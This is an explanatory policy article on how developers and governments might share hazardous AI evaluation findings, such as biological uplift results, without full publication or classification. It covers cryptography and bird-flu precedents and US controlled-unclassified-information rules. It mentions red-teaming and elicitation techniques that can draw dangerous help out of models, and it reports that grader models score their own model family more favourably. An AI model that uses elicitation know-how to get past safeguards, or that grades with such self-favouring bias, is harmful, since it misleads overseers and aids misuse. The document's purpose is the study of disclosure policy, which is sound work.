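# Sharing Sensitive AI Safety Findings Without Publishing or Classifying Them

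## What lies between publishing a finding and classifying it

AI safety findings are results about what an AI system can do, how it fails, and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep the system from giving dangerous help. The companies that build the most advanced models produce many of these findings before release, through tests called evaluations. An evaluation may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions; red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful output from the model; or an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. Most results can go straight into a public report.

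Some safety findings are risky to publish in full. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model gives real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. An outsider who doubts the result will want to see the questions, the model's answers and the techniques the testers used to get them. Someone trying to grow the virus would want the same material. Publishing everything would help that person, but if the developer publishes only the conclusion, the outsider has to take its word.

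Governments have long classified information too dangerous to publish, but classification fits most AI findings badly, for reasons explained below. Several arrangements now fall between publishing and classifying: the US rules for "controlled unclassified information", confidential testing by government institutes, an information-sharing agreement among the largest developers, confidential reports to governments, and outside review under nondisclosure terms. The test for each is whether it keeps the benefits of open checking while limiting the spread of the dangerous part.

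### Classification, and why a laboratory's own research normally falls outside it

In the United States, information is classified when the government formally marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. President Barack Obama set out the current system in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives oversees it. The level depends on the harm to national security an official expects from a leak: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials the President designates, and people with a written delegation from them may classify something for the first time.

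An official can classify a finding only if four conditions are met. The official must have that authority. The US government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced. The subject must fall within one of eight listed categories. And the official must expect disclosure to cause damage and be able to identify or describe that damage.

A finding about AI and biological weapons would fit the order's categories of classifiable information, which include weapons of mass destruction, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. But if a company made the finding by testing its own model with its own staff and money, the government neither owns nor controls it, so no official can classify it under the order, however alarming it is.

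A government contractor or grantee who believes a result needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A government team that tests a company's model produces its own information, so its report can meet the ownership condition even if the company's report on the same model does not. Separately, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. *AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton University's centre for technology policy (CITP), argues that these rules may very well apply to AI models.

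Classification makes a finding hard to check. A person may see the material only after being judged eligible, signing a nondisclosure agreement and being found to need it for a governmental function, which excludes most of the scientists who could spot a mistake. People with access may challenge the classification through official procedures, but they cannot publish a rebuttal of the finding, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has tried to rebut it.

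### Capability-relevant information and information hazards

The difficulty comes from capability-relevant information, meaning information that would help its reader build a more capable AI system or use one to cause serious harm. That reader could be a commercial or national rival or a wrongdoer, and the same detail can help both. Testers may spend weeks on elicitation, the search for prompts, software tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, cites research in which single elicitation techniques raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A full description of such a technique lets both competitors and malicious users reproduce the gain.

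An older and broader term for the general problem is "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper's categories even cover spoilers, so capability-relevant information is only a small part of what it describes. Three of its types matter for AI findings. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such detail, since a general idea, or just a demonstration that something is possible, can be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public, which helps people looking for ways to do harm pick it out from many others.

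Redacting the dangerous details addresses the first of these but does much less about the other two. Concealment can also backfire, because, as Bostrom observed, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A developer that normally describes its tests in full could create this problem by withholding the details for one model. Bostrom's paper lists ways information can cause harm, but it deliberately does not weigh those harms against the benefits of openness. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether its holder should publish it.

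### What peer scrutiny does

The opposing consideration is peer scrutiny, in which competent people who did not produce a finding check it and are free to say it is wrong. Journal review is one form, and a rival laboratory repeating the test is another, often more thorough one.

Outside review catches errors, which in AI evaluations are often mundane. McCaslin and colleagues describe marking rules so rigid that they reject a correct answer given in different units, which makes a capable model look weak. They also cite evidence that models used to grade other models' answers recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably.

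Publishing a finding allows replication, in which other people rerun the test to see whether they get the same result. To do this, they need the exact model version, prompts and scoring method. When OpenAI reported on its o3 model, it used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark of laboratory procedures from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI made the multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but nobody can compare the score with earlier ones unless OpenAI documents what it altered.

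Outsiders also challenge assumptions, which is probably the most useful thing they do for safety claims. A model may score low because it lacks the knowledge, because the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out, or because safeguards blocked answers that a determined user could still obtain. A developer with a product to launch has reason to prefer the first explanation. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients went on taking it. Even without comparable deception, ordinary optimism under a deadline would be enough to bias an AI developer's interpretation.

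Finally, later work can build on a result once other people can see how it was produced. The developers accept this. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) acknowledges that greater openness helps other researchers replicate studies, compare them and judge which methods work.

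### One evaluation, taken apart

Partial sharing is worth considering because these kinds of checking do not all need the same material. Suppose a developer gives a model called Heron 200 open-ended questions about why a virology experiment has failed and how to fix it. With its safeguards off, Heron answers 140 correctly, or 70%, while a group of working virologists averages 55%. The developer concludes that Heron could give a novice expert-level help in the laboratory.

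| Part of the evaluation | What a wrongdoer or rival gains | What a checker gains | Frontier Model Forum's advice for material of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Little, beyond a hint about which model to try | A claim, with no means of testing it | Public, unless it confirms a specific new threat |
| Score | Little | Whether the gap is larger than chance would produce | Public, at a high level where the test is private |
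| Method | Much from the elicitation techniques, little from the rest | Whether the test supports the conclusion | Outline public, detail for trusted networks |
| Test questions | A guide to the steps that matter | Whether the questions measure the right skill, and errors in the answer key | One example public, redacted if necessary; private sets stay with those who need them |
| Transcripts of Heron's answers | Working instructions, wherever Heron was right | Whether the marks were fair, and why Heron failed where it did | No separate entry; hazardous detail stays restricted |

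A reader can check whether Heron outperformed the virologists using a few harmless numbers, namely the two scores and the number of questions. If each question is treated as an independent trial and the virologists' 55% as exact, Heron's 70% on 200 questions has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so Heron is clearly ahead. On 20 questions, the margin would be about 20 points, and the same 70% would not separate Heron from the experts. The reader still can't tell from these numbers whether the questions were any good.

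Informed people disagree about how much of a test's method to publish. Knowing who wrote the questions, who marked them and which safeguards were off is of little use to an attacker, but the elicitation techniques could help an attacker more. The Frontier Model Forum would share details of these techniques only within trusted networks of relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. It admits that many experts wanted the details published and that it could not find sufficient consensus. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a detailed public description, with an exception for sensitive parts. The Forum's members are the firms whose tests are under discussion, and they have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep elicitation methods to themselves.

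Redaction can be a partial solution for the questions. McCaslin and colleagues give a model example that omits the pathogen, the genes and about 600 words of protocol, but still shows the general form of the task and notes that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. From this, a biologist could judge roughly how demanding the test is, but not whether the answer marked correct was right. Checking the answer would require both the unredacted question and the transcript, and in Heron's case the transcript contains 140 pieces of sound advice on virology.

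The danger of each part also depends on the test result. If Heron had failed nearly every question, its transcripts would mostly record bad advice. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, partly so that outsiders can assess the claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish little more than the level of risk. The Forum also suggests that developers could share a specific vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

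McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for details that remain too dangerous to publish. The developer gives these details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and the public report includes that party's statement about them. This is the simplest channel between publication and secrecy. It still requires readers to trust the third party, and they would want to know how much that party saw and whether it was free to object.

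### Five questions to ask of any channel

Those doubts apply well beyond attestation, and they can be put as five questions.

1. What passes through the channel? It may be a conclusion, a full set of transcripts or the model itself. Pre-deployment access means access to an AI model for testing before its release, and it frees testers from relying on the developer's transcripts because they can produce their own. In the United States the main government body that does this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Hindustan Times (2026), in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

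2. Who may see it? A small circle leaks less, but it may not contain anyone able to find the mistake. The most competent checker is often a rival developer, who is also the reader with most to gain from capability-relevant information.

3. What binds them? The tie may be a statute, a contract or only the wish to receive an invitation next time. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract under which a person sees information in return for limits on using or repeating it. Bostrom lists such agreements among the ordinary tools with which firms protect their intellectual capital, and one can cover an embarrassing score as easily as a dangerous protocol. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. A private contract has no such rule unless the parties write one in.

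4. Who can contradict the finding? Seeing the evidence is only part of this. A reviewer who may object to the developer and to nobody else can improve the finding, but readers outside will not learn that there was an objection. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean, a modest request that a confidential channel could meet without giving away anything dangerous.

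5. What reaches the public? The answer may be a redacted report, a one-line assurance or nothing. A column in Semafor pointed out that nobody approves new medicines by secret methods, and that secrecy about the tests does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to carry them out. In the United States the public can also ask. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request the records of federal agencies, subject to listed exemptions, and the first of these, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* sets out, is for classified records. A developer that hands an unclassified finding to an agency cannot rely on that exemption, and has to ask which other one, if any, would keep the finding from the next person who requests it.

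## Two earlier attempts: cryptography papers in 1981 and bird flu papers in 2012

Cryptographers and virologists faced this problem before AI developers did. In 1981 a committee of mostly American academics proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to an intelligence agency before publication. Thirty years later a US advisory board recommended that two journals publish the conclusions of two bird flu studies but that the methods go only to people who needed them. The cryptography reviews became routine and were still in use fifteen years later, but the bird flu proposal never took effect, and the board reversed it within four months.

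### Why the National Security Agency wanted to see academic papers

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. Until the 1970s, it had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. Then university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, including public-key cryptography, in which a person publishes the key for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret.

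*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an account written for the US National Academies, dates the first clashes to 1977. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned a professional society of engineers that papers at its coming symposium might expose their authors to prosecution under arms export law. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would support the presenters in court.

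That same year George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order. If he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons or end date and mentioned no right of appeal. The Office withdrew it in June 1978 after protests and press coverage.

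These legal tools were weaker than they looked. Secrecy orders applied to patent applications, not mathematical papers. The arms export regulations did cover technical information about cryptography, but in 1978 the Justice Department concluded in an internal memorandum that using them to stop private scientists from publishing was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a government ban imposed before publication). The memorandum was not binding, as Pierce (1984) points out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, so the threat of prosecution remained. Inman took his case to the public in a speech quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. He said that some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little."

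His reasons were that an open paper might give a foreign government a cipher the NSA could not break, or alert it to a weakness in a cipher whose messages the NSA was already reading. It might also help someone attack American codes, which stay in service for a long time. Wallerstein reports that some equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing codes to last through 2030.

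But civilians needed good codes too. Pierce cites an estimate that American banks moved some $400 billion a day by computer. The computer scientist Susan Landau wrote in 1983 that Soviet buyers had eavesdropped on calls to and from the Department of Agriculture and used what they learned to buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973 (Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*). Holding back research on encryption would leave such calls and payments exposed for longer, so it would harm security as well as academic freedom.

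### The Study Group and its procedure

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, paid for it. The group's nine members were university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The group did not seek security clearances for its members, so the academics had to judge the need for secrecy without seeing classified information.

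The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because it felt unable to assess how much secrecy the NSA needed and partly because it expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. It also rejected the NSA's outline for a new law, which, Pierce writes, would have made it a crime to publish an article on cryptography without a licence from the agency.

In January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial, which worked like this:

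1. The NSA consulted the relevant technical societies and then announced which research areas it wanted to see.
2. An author working in one of those areas could send the agency a manuscript at the same time as submitting it to a journal.
3. The agency returned the manuscript promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
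5. The author and the journal then decided what to print.

The review committee only advised, so the author did not have to follow its view. Landau adds that the NSA would not have to follow it either, and that the committee's members would hold top security clearances.

The journal's referees, who had the full text, still judged whether a theorem was correct, and so could every reader after publication. The agency's reviewers had no say in this. The scheme therefore barely affected peer scrutiny unless an author agreed to cut something, which readers would then not see.

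The Study Group let authors choose whether to submit their work for review before publication, but a federal grant could require it. When the NSF renewed the funding of Leonard Adleman, who helped invent a leading public-key system, in December 1980, it required him to report any result that might need classification and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same wording for his co-inventor Ronald Rivest. It thought the clause unnecessary because its researchers already sent their cryptography results to the NSA when they sent them to colleagues for comment. The two sides negotiated a different text, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

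### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member of the group who refused to sign on. In a minority report, he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems, so the NSA's area of interest would be hard to confine. He expected a voluntary system to become a step towards a compulsory one, and he thought the agency would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. His worry about compulsory review had some basis, because the NSA had made clear during the meetings that it was considering asking Congress for the power to review papers without their authors' consent.

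He also thought, unlike the agency, that weak civilian encryption was a bigger risk to the country than anything foreign governments would learn from journals. He believed the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others."

Others outside the group agreed with him. In July 1981 an NSF advisory panel called the proposed review "unnecessary, unprecedented" and said it would probably make it harder for American researchers to stay at the forefront of the field. The panel thought cryptography posed no greater threat to national security than many other areas of basic research did. In its view, cryptography differed from them because one government agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

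### What became of the scheme

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the agency had handled about 46 papers. It saw national security implications in two of them, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau gives a lower total for the same period, 35 papers, but also reports two with "minor changes."

Pierce nonetheless judged in 1984 that the scheme had failed, relying on a 1982 book about the NSA that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That description fits poorly with the number of papers submitted. Wallerstein estimated that the field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so even the early submissions were probably at least a quarter of its output. Submissions continued, and in 1988 Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* put the total at over 500, an average of around 70 a year since the trial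 began. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the procedure as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic work.

This is a good record, but it lacks detail on the papers that matter most. By 1988 the agency had stopped giving precise figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number" of papers. Landau also knew of at least one researcher who had withheld work because the NSA asked. That request may have prevented some harm, but if it was wrong, the people who might have shown that never saw the paper. Readers can check the several hundred other papers, but the agency had the least reason to worry about those.

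An author could also say no. In August 1989 the New York Times ran a story headlined "Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections". MDWiki's article *George Davida* cites the story for his complaint that the NSA had "bullied the academic community".

The NSA also had misgivings, including about the timing of review. Authors submitted papers to the journal and the NSA at the same time, so referees might read a radical breakthrough before any official did. The NSA called this the risk of a "blockbuster" paper and expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

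In 1987, a secrecy order came too late to have much effect. Three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing anything that an eavesdropper could reuse. They applied for a US patent in July 1986 and spent the summer giving talks about the method in Israel, Europe and the United States. The following January, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order that required them to warn every American who had learned of the method. Several American computer scientists and a reporter telephoned the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. Shamir believed that the agency had used its influence to get it lifted, but the NSA would not comment. Landau suggested that the agency wanted to preserve the comfortable relationship it had by then with researchers, whose work it could follow easily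 as long as they kept sending in their manuscripts.

Voluntary review could give a competent agency an early look at most of a small field's output and let it negotiate over the rare problem paper, but it could not stop an unwilling author from publishing. Wallerstein was cautious about applying the model to other fields because it relied so much on conditions in cryptography. The researchers mostly knew one another, troublesome papers were rare, and the reviewing agency used cryptography every day and could understand the papers. He thought the government would find it far harder to judge the security implications of a single paper in most other sciences.

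### The bird flu papers and the advice to redact them

In biology, which had no equivalent of the NSA, an independent committee called the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. In late 2011 the board examined two manuscripts, each describing laboratory-modified H5N1 avian influenza viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both.

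In December the board recommended withholding key details. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that the board feared someone could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service.) The journals would print the conclusions, and scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get the methods some other way. Even with the details redacted, people would still know that such viruses were possible, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

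The case for publishing rested on public health. Laboratories around the world were watching H5N1 for signs that it was becoming more dangerous to people, and the withheld results could show them which changes to look for. Other virologists would also need the methods to check the results. Both sides wanted flu experts to have the details, and the board's December advice depended on having a way to share them without making them public.

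### Why nobody built a way to share the details

Someone would have had to hold the full manuscripts. If a federal agency held them, they could become agency records open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials would have needed an exemption that covered unclassified papers to withhold them. Classifying the papers might have solved that, but it would have shut out most of the foreign scientists and health ministries that the board wanted to reach.

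A journal or a university could have held them instead, since the Act does not apply to private bodies. It would then have faced American export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods. The National Research Council notes that the government had applied these controls even to scientific meetings inside the United States, reasoning that a foreign listener might take the information home. The rules generally exempt openly published research. Sending the details of the bird flu papers privately to a flu laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt might therefore need an American export licence, even though printing every detail in *Nature* would not.

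The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed an export licence even to send his revised paper to *Science*, and he obtained one in April 2012.

Choosing the recipients was also a problem. The US government had paid for the research, but countries in Asia and Africa were living with the virus and supplying samples of it for international surveillance. If Washington had drawn up a list that left out their laboratories, they would have had a reason to stop sending samples. The World Health Organization could have kept a list, but it had no rules for admitting people and no means of punishing a leak. In February 2012 it convened researchers, journal editors and officials in Geneva. They concluded that national and international law was too complex for anyone to set up such a system quickly, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

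A long list of recipients would also have been hard to keep secure. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the details, independently of the others. With 100 laboratories, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The cryptographers had an easier task because their manuscripts went to one agency that already kept secrets, whereas the bird flu methods would have been useful only if they reached many people in many countries.

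The board could not fill these gaps itself. It advised the NIH director and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department would then consult the rest of the government (NSABB, 2012, press statement). In December the board had said what should not be published, but a working scheme would also have needed someone to hold the details, a rule for choosing recipients, terms that bound them, and a legal basis for refusing everyone else.

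### How the board reversed itself

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts to clarify their results, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a vote of 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after appropriate scientific review and revision.

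The lack of a sharing system was one of several things that had changed since December. According to NIH (2012), the board weighed the new information in the manuscripts, the views of influenza experts, relevant security information, and "highly pertinent but as yet unpublished epidemiologic data". In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributed the reversal to a better understanding of what his work meant for public health. The government had also issued a new policy the day before the board announced its votes. Federal agencies would now routinely review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. These reviews seemed likely to catch the next such project before journals were preparing to publish it.

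The board's reversal does not show that selective sharing of the H5N1 methods would have been a mistake. Six members still opposed releasing Fouchier's results after hearing the new evidence, and the public could not examine all of that evidence because some was unpublished or concerned security. But there was no system for sharing the details, so a vote to redact would have kept them from most of the people the board had said in December should have them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included.

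## Controlled unclassified information in US law

In December 2011, when the biosecurity board wanted only some people to see the bird flu methods, the US government had already begun to build a system for restricting unclassified information. Executive Order 13556, which President Obama had signed thirteen months earlier, created a single status called controlled unclassified information (CUI). It covers unclassified information that the executive branch holds, or that others hold for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The Information Security Oversight Office issued the detailed rules in *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), almost five years after the board's advice.

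Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the closest thing in US law to a general tier between public and classified information. It covers much less of AI safety than its name suggests, mainly because most findings start in private companies.

### One label in place of more than a hundred

Before Obama's 2010 order, agencies invented their own labels, such as "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only". A 2009 report counted more than 100 of them, many with no clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), Obama called the result an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". Agencies marked similar documents differently, withheld material from people entitled to it, and often hid their labeling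 policies.

The order put the National Archives in charge. The Archives keep a public CUI Registry, which lists every permitted category and its legal basis. Their Information Security Oversight Office supervises the agencies, as it does for classification. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), Part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the working rules. Agencies may not use other labels to control unclassified information, so an old "for official use only" stamp no longer has any force.

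CUI comes in two kinds. If the underlying law requires agencies to protect information but doesn't say how, the information is CUI Basic and gets a standard set of controls. If the law has its own handling rules, the information is CUI Specified, and those rules apply, with the Basic controls filling any gaps. Census responses, for example, are CUI Specified because only people with a special sworn status may see them, and only for statistics. In training slides, the Department of Commerce (2025) describes CUI Specified as "simply different" from CUI Basic, not more secret. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, in many cases only one or two of the controls differ.

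### Two limits on what an agency can control

Information can be designated as CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to control that type of information or specifically permits them to. The wording can be fairly indirect, such as a statute under which an agency "may" release something. But the Code of Federal Regulations expressly rules out an agency's general authority and its own risk assessments as a basis, so an official cannot designate a document as CUI just because it seems dangerous. The information must also fit a category in the Registry, and under the order, officials must not designate information as CUI if they have significant doubt about whether they should.

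Information can be CUI only if an existing rule covers its subject. No one has to expect damage from its release, whereas classification depends on expected damage to national security.

The other limit is that the definition of CUI excludes information that a body outside the executive branch "possesses and maintains in its own systems", unless the information came from an agency or someone created or held it for one. Agencies cannot override this exclusion with their own policies. The Department of Commerce's *Controlled Unclassified Information Policy* (2022), for instance, does not apply to outsiders unless an authority in the Registry extends the controls to them. The federal rule itself binds outsiders only indirectly, through contracts, grants and other agreements with an agency.

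### The Registry has no category for AI evaluations

In March 2026, the National Archives' *CUI Registry* listed more than 100 categories, from accident investigations to the tax agency's written determinations, but none for AI evaluation results. As of June 2026, its change log showed no new category since April 2020 and no changes at all since September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An agency that wants to control an AI evaluation therefore has to fit it into a category written for another purpose.

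Proprietary business information is the CUI category that best fits a developer's report. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page lists trade secrets, product research and development, and performance specifications, any of which could cover tests of an unreleased model. But the category protects the company's commercial interests. Dangerous virology in the report is protected because it appears in a confidential business document, and that basis would weaken if the company decided to publish.

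The information systems vulnerability information category covers material that could harm information systems if left unprotected. It would suit some findings from cyber evaluations, such as a report that a model had found a vulnerability in a federal network. But the National Archives' *CUI Category* page cites only two legal authorities for it, both from the statute on federal agencies' own information security, and it is doubtful that they would cover a general set of hacking exercises. The page lists no sanctions for misuse.

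The Registry also has two export control categories, whose use depends on whether the export regulations cover the technology. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page bases the research category on section 734.8(b) of those regulations. Section 734.8(a) exempts technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish (Code of Federal Regulations, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, 2023). The Department of Defense's *Export Controlled Research* gives records relating to weapons of mass destruction as an example and cites the federal policy on life sciences research that could be misused. A biological evaluation for the Defense Department might therefore fit a category when the same evaluation for a civilian agency would not.

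The category whose wording comes closest to covering capability-relevant information is a provisional one for the Department of Homeland Security. According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* page, it includes information on current or developing technology whose release could hinder the department's objectives. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so this category would rarely help it.

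A government-wide policy is enough to create a suitable category, without an act of Congress. Several categories are already based on memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Under the order, the Archives cannot refuse to include information that meets the legal test. The White House could probably create a category for hazardous AI test material with a short memorandum.

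### Four documents about one model

Suppose again that a developer's model, Heron 200, has outscored working virologists at explaining why experiments fail. The developer's own staff write up the evaluation and keep the report on the developer's own servers. The report is not CUI, so the CUI rules do not stop the developer from publishing it or emailing it to a friend, even though the transcripts contain 140 correct answers that might help someone grow a virus. Another law, such as export control, might still prohibit sharing the report.

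The developer then gives a copy to CAISI in confidence. The government now possesses that copy, and it probably fits the proprietary business category, so CAISI would have to mark and protect it. A confidentiality agreement alone would not make the copy CUI. The developer's original is not CUI because it did not come from an agency, so the developer can still publish it. But any detailed comments CAISI sends back would come from an agency, and they could be CUI even on the developer's servers.

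CAISI's staff also write 200 virology questions, some of them hazardous to publish. The government clearly owns these questions, but the legal basis for controlling them is much harder to find. They aren't a company's business information, and they don't reveal a flaw in a computer system. The Registry has categories for chemical terrorism and for several kinds of nuclear information, but no category named for biological agents. An export control category might apply to a few questions. For the rest, CAISI's judgement that they are dangerous would not count as an authority, and if officials had significant doubt about whether the questions qualified, they would have to leave them unmarked.

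CAISI could still decline to publish these questions. It could also ask an authorised official to classify them, though that would keep most virologists from seeing them. But it couldn't use a CUI marking to impose duties on a university laboratory that borrowed them. The questions have a weaker claim to protection than the developer's report, though they may well be more dangerous.

Finally, CAISI pays a small biosecurity firm to write and run another evaluation. Because the firm is working for the government, the results can be CUI even while stored on the firm's computers, if a category fits. Questions the firm had written earlier with its own money would still belong to it and fall outside the CUI system. In practice, much would depend on the contract. Mondaq's *Last Call* (2026), a law firm's guide to a proposed federal contracting rule, explains that the agency would identify the CUI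 on a standard form, and the firm would have to protect what the form listed. If the firm found anything else it believed might be CUI, it would have to notify the government within 72 hours and protect the material until officials decided.

### Who can check a controlled finding

Nobody needs a security clearance to see CUI. An agency should allow access if it serves a "lawful Government purpose", which means any activity the government recognises as within its own legal authority or that of an outside body, such as a local police force. For CUI Basic, agencies should encourage such access. CAISI could therefore ask almost any competent virologist to check how Heron's answers were graded.

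The agency should first make a written agreement with the virologist if feasible. The agreement must require the virologist to follow the CUI rules and report any failure to do so. If no agreement is possible but the agency's mission requires it to share the material, it can only tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protection. Foreign bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can also receive CUI, and the agency should encourage them to protect it as far as possible.

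Many more people can receive CUI than can receive classified information, but the agency still chooses who they are. The rule gives nobody a right of access enforceable in court. An uninvited virologist who doubts the Heron result would have to persuade CAISI that checking it served a government purpose. CAISI would have little reason to agree if it expected an embarrassing answer. Congress, the courts and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, can receive CUI without signing an agreement.

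An agency can restrict access further with a limited dissemination marking. These markings can limit a document to federal employees, keep it from foreigners or restrict it to people named on an attached list. The bird flu board could have used such a list in 2011, but someone would have had to compile it. Only the agency that designated the information may apply these markings, and it must choose them from the Registry. An official who still has significant doubt after consulting the agency's policy should leave the marking off.

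Suppose the invited virologist finds that CAISI has marked some of Heron's wrong answers as right. They can tell CAISI, but publishing the correction is harder, because controlled material stays controlled when someone paraphrases it in a new document. It would help to mark each paragraph separately, which the Code of Federal Regulations encourages agencies to do. CAISI could mark the questions and transcripts as controlled and leave the scores and the description of the scoring unmarked. The virologist could then dispute the scores more openly, as long as no other agreement prevented it. If CAISI put only a general banner on the report, readers would have trouble telling which parts were safe to discuss.

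### Ending the controls

Agencies should remove the controls as soon as practicable once information no longer needs them. Where feasible, they must set a date or event for this at the start, and any holder must be able to verify that the event has happened. A preset date or event would suit the Frontier Model Forum's idea of sharing a vulnerability more widely after a fix or a set period. The trigger could be "twelve months after 1 March", but not "when the developer's internal tests no longer reproduce the problem", because most holders could not check that. Removing the controls does not authorise publication, and the controls still apply after a leak.

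People who lawfully hold CUI can challenge its designation. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give an expected timetable, let the challenger make a case and name the official who will decide. It must also allow anonymous challenges and protect challengers from retribution. A challenger who loses can go to the Information Security Oversight Office and then appeal through the Office of Management and Budget to the President. Everyone should continue to treat the material as controlled until the dispute is resolved, and the rule sets no deadline for a decision.

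The virologist could use these provisions to challenge the label, by arguing that CAISI had no basis for controlling a table of scores, but not to force CAISI to correct the table. Agencies also may not use CUI markings to conceal negligence, ineptitude or embarrassing circumstances, so the virologist could object on that ground too. Under the rule, improper marking is misuse, as is improper disclosure.

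### A marking does not settle a public records request

If a journalist uses the Freedom of Information Act to request CAISI's copy of the Heron report, CAISI cannot refuse just because the report is CUI. Under the order, the designation has no bearing on decisions made under laws that require disclosure or leave it to an agency's discretion. CAISI would have to decide whether one of the Act's exemptions covers the report's content, even if the report had been marked by mistake or not marked at all.

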